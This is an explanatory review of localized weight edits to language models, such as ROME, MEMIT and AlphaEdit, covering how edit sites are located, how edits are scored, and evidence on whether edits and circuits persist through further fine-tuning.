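# Testing whether a localized model edit survives further training

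## What a localized edit is and how its success is usually scored

A localized edit is a change to a small part of a trained language model's weights, meant to alter one fact, skill or behaviour and leave the rest alone. Researchers make such edits to correct an outdated fact, remove private or dangerous material, or improve a skill without retraining the whole model. They choose which part to change by localization, which means searching the model's internals for the place the target behaviour seems to depend on. They usually score the edit immediately after making it. But developers often train an edited model further, which can change the edited weights. An edit's durability is how much of its effect remains after a stated amount and kind of later training. Most of the direct evidence on durability dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights.

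### The parts of a model that an edit can change

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training, most of them arranged in matrices, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular prompt, so they change with the prompt.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model keeps a vector called the hidden state, which a stack of layers revises. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, for example from a name near the start of a sentence to its last word. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately. One matrix expands the vector, a simple nonlinear function turns some of its entries up or down, and a second matrix projects the result back to the original size. Each block adds its output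 to the hidden state, and after the last layer the model turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a single weight matrix as the smallest unit of change, called a component, and counts four in attention (query, key, value and output) and two in the MLP.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It compares the model's output with a desired output, calculates the small change to each weight that would reduce the error, applies those changes, and repeats this many times. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are example inputs paired with the outputs the developer wants. Ordinary fine-tuning does not mark which weights were edited or protect them from change.

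### Locating

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. The method runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model gets "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers store every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model will probably get the city wrong. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore the stored activation at one layer and one token, then let the computation continue from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the answer depends on something in that activation. The activation's indirect effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle" compared with the corrupted run. The total effect is how much that probability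 drops from the clean run to the corrupted run.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 over the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP's contribution at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, and concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject. But tracing manipulates activations, while an edit changes weights, so the inference from which state matters to which matrix to edit needs its own test.

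Causal tracing in this form restores one site at a time, whereas circuit discovery looks for a circuit, the subset of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search with an algorithm called ACDC. One of the paper's tasks uses sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. The researcher also needs corrupted sentences that give the model no reason to avoid any particular two-digit ending. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each connection, it replaces the normal activation with the one from a corrupted sentence and measures how much further the predictions move from the original model's predictions. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC permanently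 removes the connection. Otherwise, it keeps the connection and goes on to test those that feed into it.

On the war sentences, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Conmy and colleagues report that the algorithm failed in some other settings and that its results were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted inputs. ACDC is also slow because it tests connections one by one, whereas edge attribution patching estimates the importance of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. These estimates match the measured effects only loosely, with an R² of about 0.27 on one task, but according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) the method still recovers known circuits better than ACDC, because the ranking of the connections matters more than the exact size of each effect.

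Causal tracing and circuit discovery both work by overwriting an activation, rerunning the model, and measuring the change. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) lists "causal tracing" as one of several names for this operation. Both methods map the model as it was before the edit.

### Updating with a formula: ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Meng and colleagues followed their tracing result with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats W, the second matrix of an MLP block, as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key k is a vector that encodes the subject, and the value Wk is a vector that encodes the information retrieved about that subject.

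To change a fact, ROME first needs the subject's key. It takes the vector that reaches W at the last token of the subject's name and averages it over a set of short random texts placed before the name. Next it searches for a value v that would make the model give the new answer if the MLP block returned it. This search uses gradient descent, but on the vector v alone, with a penalty that keeps the model's general idea of the subject from drifting. Only then does the method touch the weights, with a single formula:

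Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix, and C is the uncentred covariance of the keys the layer normally receives. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. The formula exactly solves a constrained least-squares problem in which the edited matrix must map k to v while disturbing the stored pairs as little as possible. Researchers call this a closed-form update because it takes one calculation and no training loop.

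Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, let the key be k = (1, 0), and let the wanted value be v = (0, 2). Before the edit the matrix returns Wk = (1, 0), so the gap v − Wk is (−1, 2). With C the identity, C⁻¹k is just k, and the denominator is 1. That leaves Λ = (−1, 2), and the update is Λ as a column times k as a row:

```
Ŵ  =  | 1  0 |  +  | -1  0 |  =  | 0  0 |
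      | 0  1 |     |  2  0 |     | 2  1 |
```

The edited matrix Ŵ has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 2), as intended, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1). The edit also changes the output for keys that overlap with the edited one. For example, (1, 1) used to come out unchanged and now comes out as (0, 3). Such overlap is one source of side effects, and the covariance term in the full formula is meant to steer the update away from directions that many other keys use. Later training can also change the edited output, whatever its purpose. If fine-tuning adds a matrix D to Ŵ, the output for the edited key k shifts by Dk, which here is the first column of D.

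ROME writes one fact into one matrix. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT, which *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses as its representative of the family. MEMIT stacks the new keys into a matrix K₁ and computes, for each layer,

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

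where R is the error that the old weights make on the new facts and C₀ is a weighted covariance of the old keys. It also spreads the work. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order: the lowest closes a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. After 10,000 insertions into GPT-J, MEMIT produced the new answer for 96.7 per cent of the edited prompts, against 21.0 per cent for ROME applied one fact after another.

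The C₀ term in MEMIT penalizes disturbing old knowledge but doesn't forbid it. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this penalty with a constraint. It collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, finds the directions that those keys leave practically unused (the null space), and projects every update onto them. In theory, the edited matrix then gives the same output as before for every protected key. If the protected key in the example above is (1, 1), the edited matrix has rows (0, 1) and (2, −1). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 2) and returns (1, 1) unchanged, but (0, 1), which was not protected, now goes to (1, −1).

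The published scores fit that picture. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight LLaMA3, AlphaEdit got the new fact across in 98.9 per cent of cases, where MEMIT managed 65.7. Its score for leaving neighbouring facts alone was 67.9, the best of the methods compared but well below the unedited model's 89.5. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same three figures. They then kept going, and found that performance held up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. (They also describe MEMIT as having no term that protects existing knowledge. The C₀ in the original formula is such a term, if a soft one.)

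### Updating by restricted training, or by writing in a direction

The formula methods suit facts that a researcher can express as subject, relation and object. Skills such as arithmetic can't be expressed this way, so researchers more often edit them by training. In the procedure that Chen and colleagues call "locate-then-update", researchers use circuit discovery to find the components that matter for the target task, freeze all the others, and fine-tune the ones they found in the ordinary way. Training minimizes the error on the target task plus a weighted error on the tasks the model should retain. For unlearning, the removal of knowledge or a skill, the update may instead increase the error on the unwanted material.

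A different kind of update starts from a direction in activation space. A researcher can find the direction for a behaviour by averaging the activations over prompts that show it and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs is called steering, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher can also use the direction to make a permanent change to the weights. Adding it to a block's constant (bias) term shifts the block's output in that direction on every input. Replacing a weight matrix W with (I − rrᵀ)W, where r is the direction scaled to length 1, removes the component along r from the matrix's output. With r = (1, 0) and W the identity, the result has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the first coordinate of every output is zero. Such a change is a localized edit only if the researcher confines it to a few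 chosen components. Applying it to every matrix in the model is not localized, even though the change has a simple form.

Knowledge Neurons, an early related method, hardly worked on GPT-2 XL when Meng and colleagues used it as a comparison. It selects neurons by a gradient-based attribution score and adds scaled word vectors to the matching rows of the MLP weights.

### The usual scores

Most editing papers score factual edits with some version of the measures that Meng and colleagues defined for CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 deliberately false statements. A factual edit might, for example, make a model say that Michael Jordan plays baseball.

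- Efficacy is the share of edits for which the edited model finds the new answer more probable than the old one on the editing prompt itself, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".
- Paraphrase success, or generalization, applies the same criterion to rewordings such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?"
- Neighbourhood success, or specificity, uses similar subjects for which the old answer is true and should stay so. Kobe Bryant should still play basketball. The score is the share of these prompts on which the old answer remains more probable than the new one.

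The combined score is the harmonic mean, so a single low value pulls it down. Meng and colleagues found these percentages on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
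| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Efficacy alone barely distinguishes the methods here, since plain fine-tuning also reaches 100. ROME's advantage is in the other two columns. The efficacy criterion is also lenient, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. An edit can therefore pass even if the model would write something else, and the unedited model already passes in 22 per cent of cases. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset that many editing papers report beside CounterFact, the new answer must be the model's top choice. But zsRE checks for side effects with unrelated facts chosen at random, and Meng and colleagues concede that this hardly detects damage, because damage tends to affect facts close to the edited one.

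Unlearning aims to make a model perform worse on specific material. Forget efficacy measures how far performance on that material has dropped, ideally to the level of a model that never learned it. Retain utility measures how much of the performance on everything else remains. The exact tests vary by benchmark, but the two scores have to be read together, because a model that fails at everything would also show high forget efficacy.

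Meng and colleagues score the model immediately after the edit, with no training in between. Sequential editing is a partial exception. Suresh and Hariharan write 2,000 facts in 20 batches of 100 and report an average over all of them, so 19 further updates follow the first batch. But those updates are edits of the same kind, and AlphaEdit includes a term to preserve earlier edits, which a fine-tuning run on other data lacks.

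### Three claims behind one good score

A high immediate score is direct evidence only that the model's behaviour has changed on the kind of prompt tested. Meng and colleagues note that their edits work in only one direction, so a model edited on "The Space Needle is in" needs a separate edit for the sentence that starts from the city and asks for the landmark. The model may also retain the old answer after it starts giving the new one. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that deletes about 10 per cent of the weights in the matrix ROME had edited. In GPT-2 XL, the mask made the model prefer the original fact again for 82 per cent of edits not used to train the mask. The mask can hardly have supplied facts it wasn't trained on, and Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without overwriting them.

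The same score does not directly measure whether the change will last, though readers often take it as a sign that it will. Two edits with identical scores may be stored very differently in the weights, and the only way to tell them apart is to train the model further and test again. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that earlier edits failed as new ones were added, which gives reason to doubt that an edit's effect persists by default.

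The remaining claim is that the edit works because localization found the right place. Supporting it requires making the same edit elsewhere and showing that it does worse. Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL, and the edits generalized best around layer 18, at the last token of the subject, within the region that causal tracing had picked out. This is evidence for the claim, but it covers only averages over many facts and scores taken immediately after the edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also reported a mismatch between the layers that causal tracing identifies and the layers where edits succeed.

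Whether an edit lasts is a separate question from whether it was made in the right place. An edit might survive months of further training even if its location was arbitrary, or disappear after a few hundred steps even if its location was exactly right. There is seldom any dispute that the methods above change behaviour. The evidence from here on concerns whether the change lasts and whether the chosen location has anything to do with it.

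## The case for scoring an edit right after it is made

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that most studies evaluate edits in isolation from whatever happens to the model next. Researchers seldom argue for stopping at the immediate score, but there is a good case for it.

### Reasons to leave later training out

A score taken right after an edit measures only the edit. A score taken after fine-tuning also depends on the training data, the learning rate and the number of steps. If 60 per cent of the edits survive, the losses may be due to weak edits or heavy training, and two laboratories that trained differently would report different figures for the same editing method.

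Scoring an edit right away is also quick. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, timed several ways of scoring an edited model. The fastest took three seconds and most of the others took less than two minutes. Only grading by a second language model was slow, at about eleven hours if it graded the answers one at a time. A durability score needs at least one fine-tuning run before scoring can begin, and Cheng and colleagues tested 254 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. Quick tests are also easier to repeat. Suresh and Hariharan checked AlphaEdit's published scores and got nearly the same numbers.

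Sometimes a developer corrects a fact in a finished model and deploys it without training it further. A score taken right after the edit is then the right measure. This holds only as long as nobody trains the model again, which a developer who releases the weights can't guarantee.

Finally, a developer who loses an edit can make it again. ROME and MEMIT need only a formula and a list of the wanted facts. Cheng and colleagues object that re-editing after every adaptation may be costly, and Gu and colleagues have some evidence that the second attempt can also work less well. They wrote 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, overwrote them with 1,000 conflicting ones, and then wrote the first set back. After each round they had the model choose between its original answer and the current target. With AlphaEdit, it chose the target 79.4 per cent of the time after the first round but only 56.8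 per cent after the third, which had the same targets. The model was edited in between, not fine-tuned on other data, so the result shows only that re-editing can fall short. Re-editing also requires somebody to notice the loss and want the edit back. If the edit removed dangerous material from an open model, the person who fine-tunes it later may not want to restore the edit.

Cheng and colleagues report cases in which implanted facts persisted through later fine-tuning, as do Wen and Zhang (2025) in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. These cases give some support to scoring an edit right after it is made.

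### What "permanent" means

The implied view sometimes shows in the wording. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, presents a method for making "permanent" edits to image classifiers. He first trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the classifier's activations as a few active features. He then picks the feature that is most active for a class, such as "church", and rescales the weights of the classifier's final layer. To suppress the feature, he replaces each weight w with

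w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the feature's contribution to the activation that w multiplies, and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1, a weight with c = 0.5 is half its former size, and a weight with c = 0 stays as it was. In ResNet-18, a small image classifier, this edit reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and left the other nine classes largely alone. The method worked about as well on a vision transformer, and less cleanly on a dataset with 100 classes.

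Flovik calls his edits "permanent" to distinguish them from steering, which stops when the researcher switches it off. The word is correct in that sense, but he measured accuracy straight after the edit and never trained an edited model further. The method he used to prepare his classifiers could remove such an edit. He took models pretrained on ImageNet, replaced the final layer, and fine-tuned them on a new set of classes. SALVE edits that same layer, so adapting an edited classifier this way would discard the edit along with the old layer.

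*SALVE* reports that training before the edit affects how well the edit works. The edit could suppress every class when the classifier had been fine-tuned in batches of 8 to 16 images, but it could fully suppress only some classes when the batches had 64 to 128. Training after the edit might matter as well, but *SALVE* doesn't test that, and image classifiers are only an indirect guide to language models.

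### Scores that are too high from the start

An immediate score can mislead even if nobody trains the model again. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model had answered wrongly from three widely used question-answering datasets, including 12,715 for Llama-2-7b-chat. They corrected each answer with a separate edit to the original model. They then tested each edited model like any other question-answering model, putting instructions in the prompt and letting the model write freely until it stopped. A second language model judged the answers.

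Yang and colleagues compare the 38.5 per cent average success rate of six editing methods with the 96.8 per cent reported earlier. Harder questions can't explain the gap, because the same six methods also average 96.8 per cent on this model and these questions under the usual editing tests.

| Method | Usual test (%) | Realistic test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
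| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | 96.8 | 38.5 |

Yang and colleagues trace the gap mainly to teacher forcing. A model normally writes an answer by predicting one token, adding it to the text, and predicting the next token from the result. Under teacher forcing, the tester adds the correct token each time, whatever the model predicted. Developers use this to stabilize training, but in a test it reveals the answer to the model. One question in the study is who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", and the target answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The edited model first predicts "Beyoncé". The tester counts one error but continues from "BC", and the model then predicts "Jean". Next it predicts "is" instead of "and", the tester corrects it again, and it finishes with "Toby" and "Gad", so three of the five words are counted as correct.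 Without these corrections, the model writes "Beyoncé is the writer", which gets no credit.

Teacher forcing also reveals the length of the answer, because the test ends where the correct answer ends. Edited models often go wrong after that point. For a question about April Fools' Day with the target "April 1st", one model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Yang and colleagues measured the effects of leaking the words and leaking the length separately on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions with instructions in the prompt. ROME's score fell from 93.0 to 85.1 per cent when the model had to continue from its own words. When the model also had to stop by itself, the score fell from 78.3 to 55.6 per cent, with a language model as the judge in both cases. For every method tested except GRACE, leaking the length inflated the score more than leaking the words.

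Part of the gap between 38.5 and 96.8 comes from models that gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One correctly names the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeats the name over and over. A user would call that a failure, but the old answer hasn't come back. The average also depends on GRACE and WISE, which store new knowledge in added modules instead of changing a chosen part of the existing weights. ROME and MEMIT kept about 60 per cent of their usual scores. The usual scores therefore overstate the success of localized edits by a lot, but by less than the gap between the averages.

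### Negated and true-or-false questions

The realistic test still uses the question whose answer the edit was meant to change. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the question. They applied nine methods of the ROME and MEMIT family to two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then had the edited model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should name a language other than English.

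After MEMIT edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the CounterFact data, the model gave the new answer for 98.2 per cent of ordinary prompts and 69.4 per cent of negated ones. When Liu and colleagues instead made the edits with negated sentences, the model still gave the target word for 81.5 per cent of ordinary prompts. They conclude that such edits mostly tie a name to a target word and make little use of the words in between.

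That is plausible because these methods take their key at the last token of the subject's name, before a model that processes text from left to right has reached "is" or "is not." The key for "Darrieux" is therefore the same in both sentences, so the edited matrix returns the same value. Only later computation can take the "not" into account.

Their other test put the new fact into a statement and had the model judge it true or false. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT scored 93.4 per cent on the usual measure and 37.3 per cent on this one. After a successful edit every statement should count as true, so a model that guessed would score around 50 per cent. MEMIT scored below that, so the model seems to have often judged by the old fact.

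Liu and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, one of the four, Llama-3 gave the new answer to only 4 to 8 per cent of the negated prompts, while MEMIT reached 77.5 per cent on the ordinary ones. Their main results also don't include an unedited model for comparison. An unedited model might complete "is not" with "French" quite often, in which case part of the failure would come from how the model handles negation. The weakness looks real, but it's hard to say how much of it the edits cause.

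### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu and colleagues edited facts from zsRE into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit and two newer methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit. They then gave the model a multiple-choice question with its original answer and the edited answer as options. They call it "surface compliance" when the model gives the edited answer in an open-ended response but doesn't choose it from the options.

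| Model | Teacher forcing (%) | Free writing (%) | Chooses new answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

With teacher forcing, even the unedited model scores 45.7 per cent on facts it has not been given. RLEdit and UltraEdit do well, but not when the model has to choose an answer. Gu and colleagues write that both then fall below the unedited model, although the figures here put them slightly above it. UltraEdit's 37.3 per cent is no clear improvement on making no edit, because the unedited model averaged 38 to 41 per cent across three wordings of the question.

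AlphaEdit, the only one of the three in the ROME and MEMIT family, passes this multiple-choice test about as often as it passes the free-writing test. But when the prompt also contained text supporting the original answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer only 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.0 per cent for the unedited model. This fits Holmov and colleagues' finding that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without overwriting them. Choosing an option is also just behaviour on one kind of prompt, so it can't show directly what the weights store, although Gu and colleagues treat the multiple-choice result as a sign of what the model's memory contains.

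### Whether failing a stricter test predicts decay

These stricter tests remove one source of overstatement, and most of them are still quick to run. The multiple-choice test took Gu and colleagues less than a minute. But the stricter tests don't measure durability, because nobody fine-tunes the model between the edit and the test.

These studies come closest to testing further training when they make edits in sequence. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, the success of ROME and MEMIT under the realistic test fell to 0.2 per cent or less on all three models. That figure doesn't distinguish old edits that the model lost from new edits that never took effect, and both occurred in a smaller run with MEMIT. *ForgetBench* (2026) distinguishes them by scoring recent and older edits separately. It also estimates a half-life, the number of further edits after which retention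 drops to half its initial level. Both studies test only the effect of later edits.

Failing a stricter test might still be an early sign that an edit won't last. If an edit leaves the old answer available, or depends on a link between one name and one word, later training might undo it more easily. Nobody appears to have tested this. The ordinary immediate score is not enough to predict retention, since every edit in Wen and Zhang's study succeeded at first, yet retention differed between methods. The stricter tests may not help much either. AlphaEdit did best on Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, but Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning generally removed its edits more easily than MEMIT's. Gu and colleagues did not include MEMIT, so the two results can't establish whether the stricter tests predict retention.

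To test whether an early score predicts which edits survive, a researcher could take edits that all succeed on the usual measure and sort them by whether they also pass the negation and multiple-choice tests. The researcher could then fine-tune the model and compare the share of edits lost in each group. If the edits that failed the stricter tests were lost more often, a one-minute test could identify edits that are likely to be lost before anyone fine-tunes the model.

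## The case that the chosen location goes out of date during training

An edit can fail because training changes which components a task depends on. Localization finds those components only in the current weights, so Chen and colleagues argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* that it is a poor guide to training. Suppose a task depends on components B1 and B2 today, but unrestricted fine-tuning would make it depend on A1 and A2 instead. A developer who follows the locate-then-update procedure trains B1 and B2 and freezes everything else, including A1 and A2.

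In this argument, the circuit moves during the edit itself, a fine-tuning run of ten epochs (passes through the data). Chen and colleagues don't train the model again afterwards, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether an edit survives further training. If a circuit can move during one fine-tuning run, it can presumably move during the next one too, which may leave the earlier edit in components that the task no longer uses.

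### Three measures of change in a circuit

Chen and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the paths along which one component's output reaches another. Each attention block has many heads, and each head has its own four matrices. Mistral-7B, one of their two models, therefore has thousands of attention components but only 64 MLP components, two in each of its 32 layers.

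An edge's effect, I, is how much the model's output changes when they corrupt that edge, as ACDC does. Circuit Distance (CD) compares these effects at two points in training, when the weights are θ and θ′:

CD = Σ |I(θ) − I(θ′)|, summed over all edges

Take three edges that lead into the same component.

| Edge comes from | Effect before training | Effect after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
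| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The changes add up to 0.8. Chen and colleagues divide this total by the range of the effects so that they can compare tasks. The effects here run from 0.1 to 0.6, so the range is 0.5 and the distance is 1.6. If a developer kept only the edges with an effect above 0.25, the circuit would include A and B before training, and B and D afterwards. A developer who froze D at the start would have frozen a component that the task came to depend on.

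A large CD shows that the effects changed, but the task may still depend on the same components. If training doubled all three effects, to 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the changes would add up to 1.0, more than in the example, but the edges would keep the same order of importance.

Circuit Stability (CS) measures how far a circuit depends on the examples that the researcher used to find it:

CS = E[ρ(C_s, C_s′)]

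Here s and s′ are two random samples, each with 20 per cent of the task's data, and C_s and C_s′ are the circuits found from them. E is the average over such pairs, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between the edge effects. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, while ranking three edges 1, 2, 3 in one sample and 1, 3, 2 in the other gives 0.5. Chen and colleagues take a high CS to mean that the model's way of doing the task has settled, and a low CS to mean that it is still changing. They take a high CD together with a high CS to mean that a settled mechanism has moved to new components.

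Circuit Conflict (CC) concerns two tasks at once, the target task and one that the model should retain. Counting the components that both circuits share would be misleading, because a task may be able to use either of two components. Chen and colleagues therefore translate each circuit into a logical formula Φ, a list of clauses that must all be true. A solver then looks for the smallest group of clauses that contradict each other:

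CC = min UNSAT(Φ_target ∧ Φ_retained)

For example, "A or B" is compatible with "not A", since B can still be true. Adding "not B" makes the three clauses contradictory, so CC would be 3. In the experiments, CC is mostly between 1,000 and 1,300.

### How far circuits move when nothing is frozen

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B for 10 epochs and extracted the circuit at 20 steps in each. The five target tasks were arithmetic, true-or-false logic, film review sentiment, pronoun gender, and Winogrande, in which the model picks the noun that fills a gap. The model also had to retain its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. When no parameters were frozen, the circuits changed substantially during training.

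Chen and colleagues attribute most of the movement to attention. Earlier research associates attention with skills, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the prompt, and MLP blocks with stored facts. The team therefore compared two skill tasks with two knowledge tasks on Mistral-7B. CD values are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Task | Kind | CD, attention | CD, MLP | CS, attention | CS, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
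| Induction (continue a pattern) | Skill | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reverse (reverse a list) | Skill | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER (facts) | Knowledge | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE (facts) | Knowledge | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The circuits for the knowledge tasks moved less and were more stable, in both attention and MLP blocks. The comparison between attention and MLP blocks is less reliable, because CD is a sum over edges, the attention part has far more components, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether they corrected for that. They also write that skill tasks hardly change the MLP part of the circuit, yet the CD of that part is almost twice as high on the skill tasks as on the knowledge tasks. On the gender task, the MLP part moved slightly more than the attention part (0.95 against 0.89).

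Circuits also moved on tasks that the model had already mastered. Chen and colleagues trained the model on 500 examples from each of three tasks, all of which it already answered correctly. The attention CD was still between 0.80 and 1.06, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 on tasks that the model did badly at the start. Accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, so improvement at the task can't explain the change in the circuit. The movement was larger when the model had to retain more tasks at once, rising from 1.43 with no retained task to 1.85 with ten. The amount of data made little difference, and the attention CD stayed between 1.50 and 1.57 with anything from 500 to 100,000 examples.

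Some of this distance may be measurement error. A CS of 0.59 means that two samples of the same data, run through the same weights, rank the edges quite differently, so circuits found from them would be some distance apart even without training. Chen and colleagues don't report that distance, and their CD starts at zero only because it compares the first circuit with itself. The tasks with the highest CD also tend to have the lowest CS, as measurement error would produce.

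The choice of discovery method matters even more. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two methods to look for circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. On the same task, the components that both methods found made up only 23 per cent of those that either found. The overlap was 56 per cent when they applied one method to two different tasks. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same method before and after training. But to show how much of a CD figure is due to training, they would also have to report the distance between two circuits found in the same model with no training in between.

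Earlier studies disagree about how much of a circuit changes during fine-tuning. Two studies from 2024, by Prakash and colleagues and by Chhabra and colleagues, found that fine-tuning only added components to the existing circuit. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies often used tasks the models already did well, such as one on which GPT-2 scores about 98 per cent. They chose five kinds of maths problem on which their models did poorly, and compared the circuits at successive checkpoints during fine-tuning. The edges changed at two to three times the rate of the nodes, which stayed largely the same. Both changed more slowly as accuracy rose.

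That difference matters because a localized edit applies to chosen nodes, while CD counts edges. If only the connections between a task's components change, CD would be high, but a list of components to train would still be useful.

Studies that compare activations instead of circuits are inconclusive, because the amount of change they find can depend on the measure. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the representations in OLMo2-32B before and after fine-tuning, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, also found that the activations pointed in almost the same direction as before. But when he passed them through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the active features differed significantly.

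### Free, located and random updating

Chen and colleagues tested localization itself by fine-tuning Mistral-7B in three ways. In free updating, they trained every component. In located updating, they trained only the 800 components in the task's starting circuit, roughly a fifth of the total. In random updating, they trained 800 components chosen at random, with the same split between attention and MLP.

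On arithmetic, located updating beat free updating on both the target task and the retained task, and it produced less conflict between them. But it had no substantial advantage over random updating, which trained 800 arbitrary components. Without that comparison, the gain over free updating would have appeared to come from the circuit. Restricted updating also beat free updating on the other four tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from training fewer weights, which makes the optimization simpler.

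They attribute the lack of advantage over random updating to the frozen components. They argue that the starting circuit contains only some of the components the task will need, so freezing the others obstructs training about as much as freezing a random selection would. They also point out that the circuit moved further under restricted updating than under free updating. That fits their account, but a simpler explanation may be that each component probably has to change more to produce the same result when only a fifth of them can change.

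As further support, they varied the number of trained components from 500 to 4,000 on the arithmetic task. They report that located updating did best, and overtook random updating, at about 3,000 to 3,500 components, which they take to be enough to include the parts that matter later. But at that size they were training nearly 80 per cent of the components, which they concede is close to ordinary fine-tuning. A random choice of 80 per cent would also include most of the same components. The differences in accuracy were also small, with both located and random updating scoring between 0.71 and 0.76 at every size.

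On the retained task, accuracy stayed between 0.24 and 0.27. A model that guessed on four-option questions would score 0.25, so we can't tell from these runs which strategy protects the retained task better. Chen and colleagues also write that accuracy on arithmetic never rose above its level before training, but this contradicts their results for free updating, where arithmetic starts below 40 per cent and gains 33 points.

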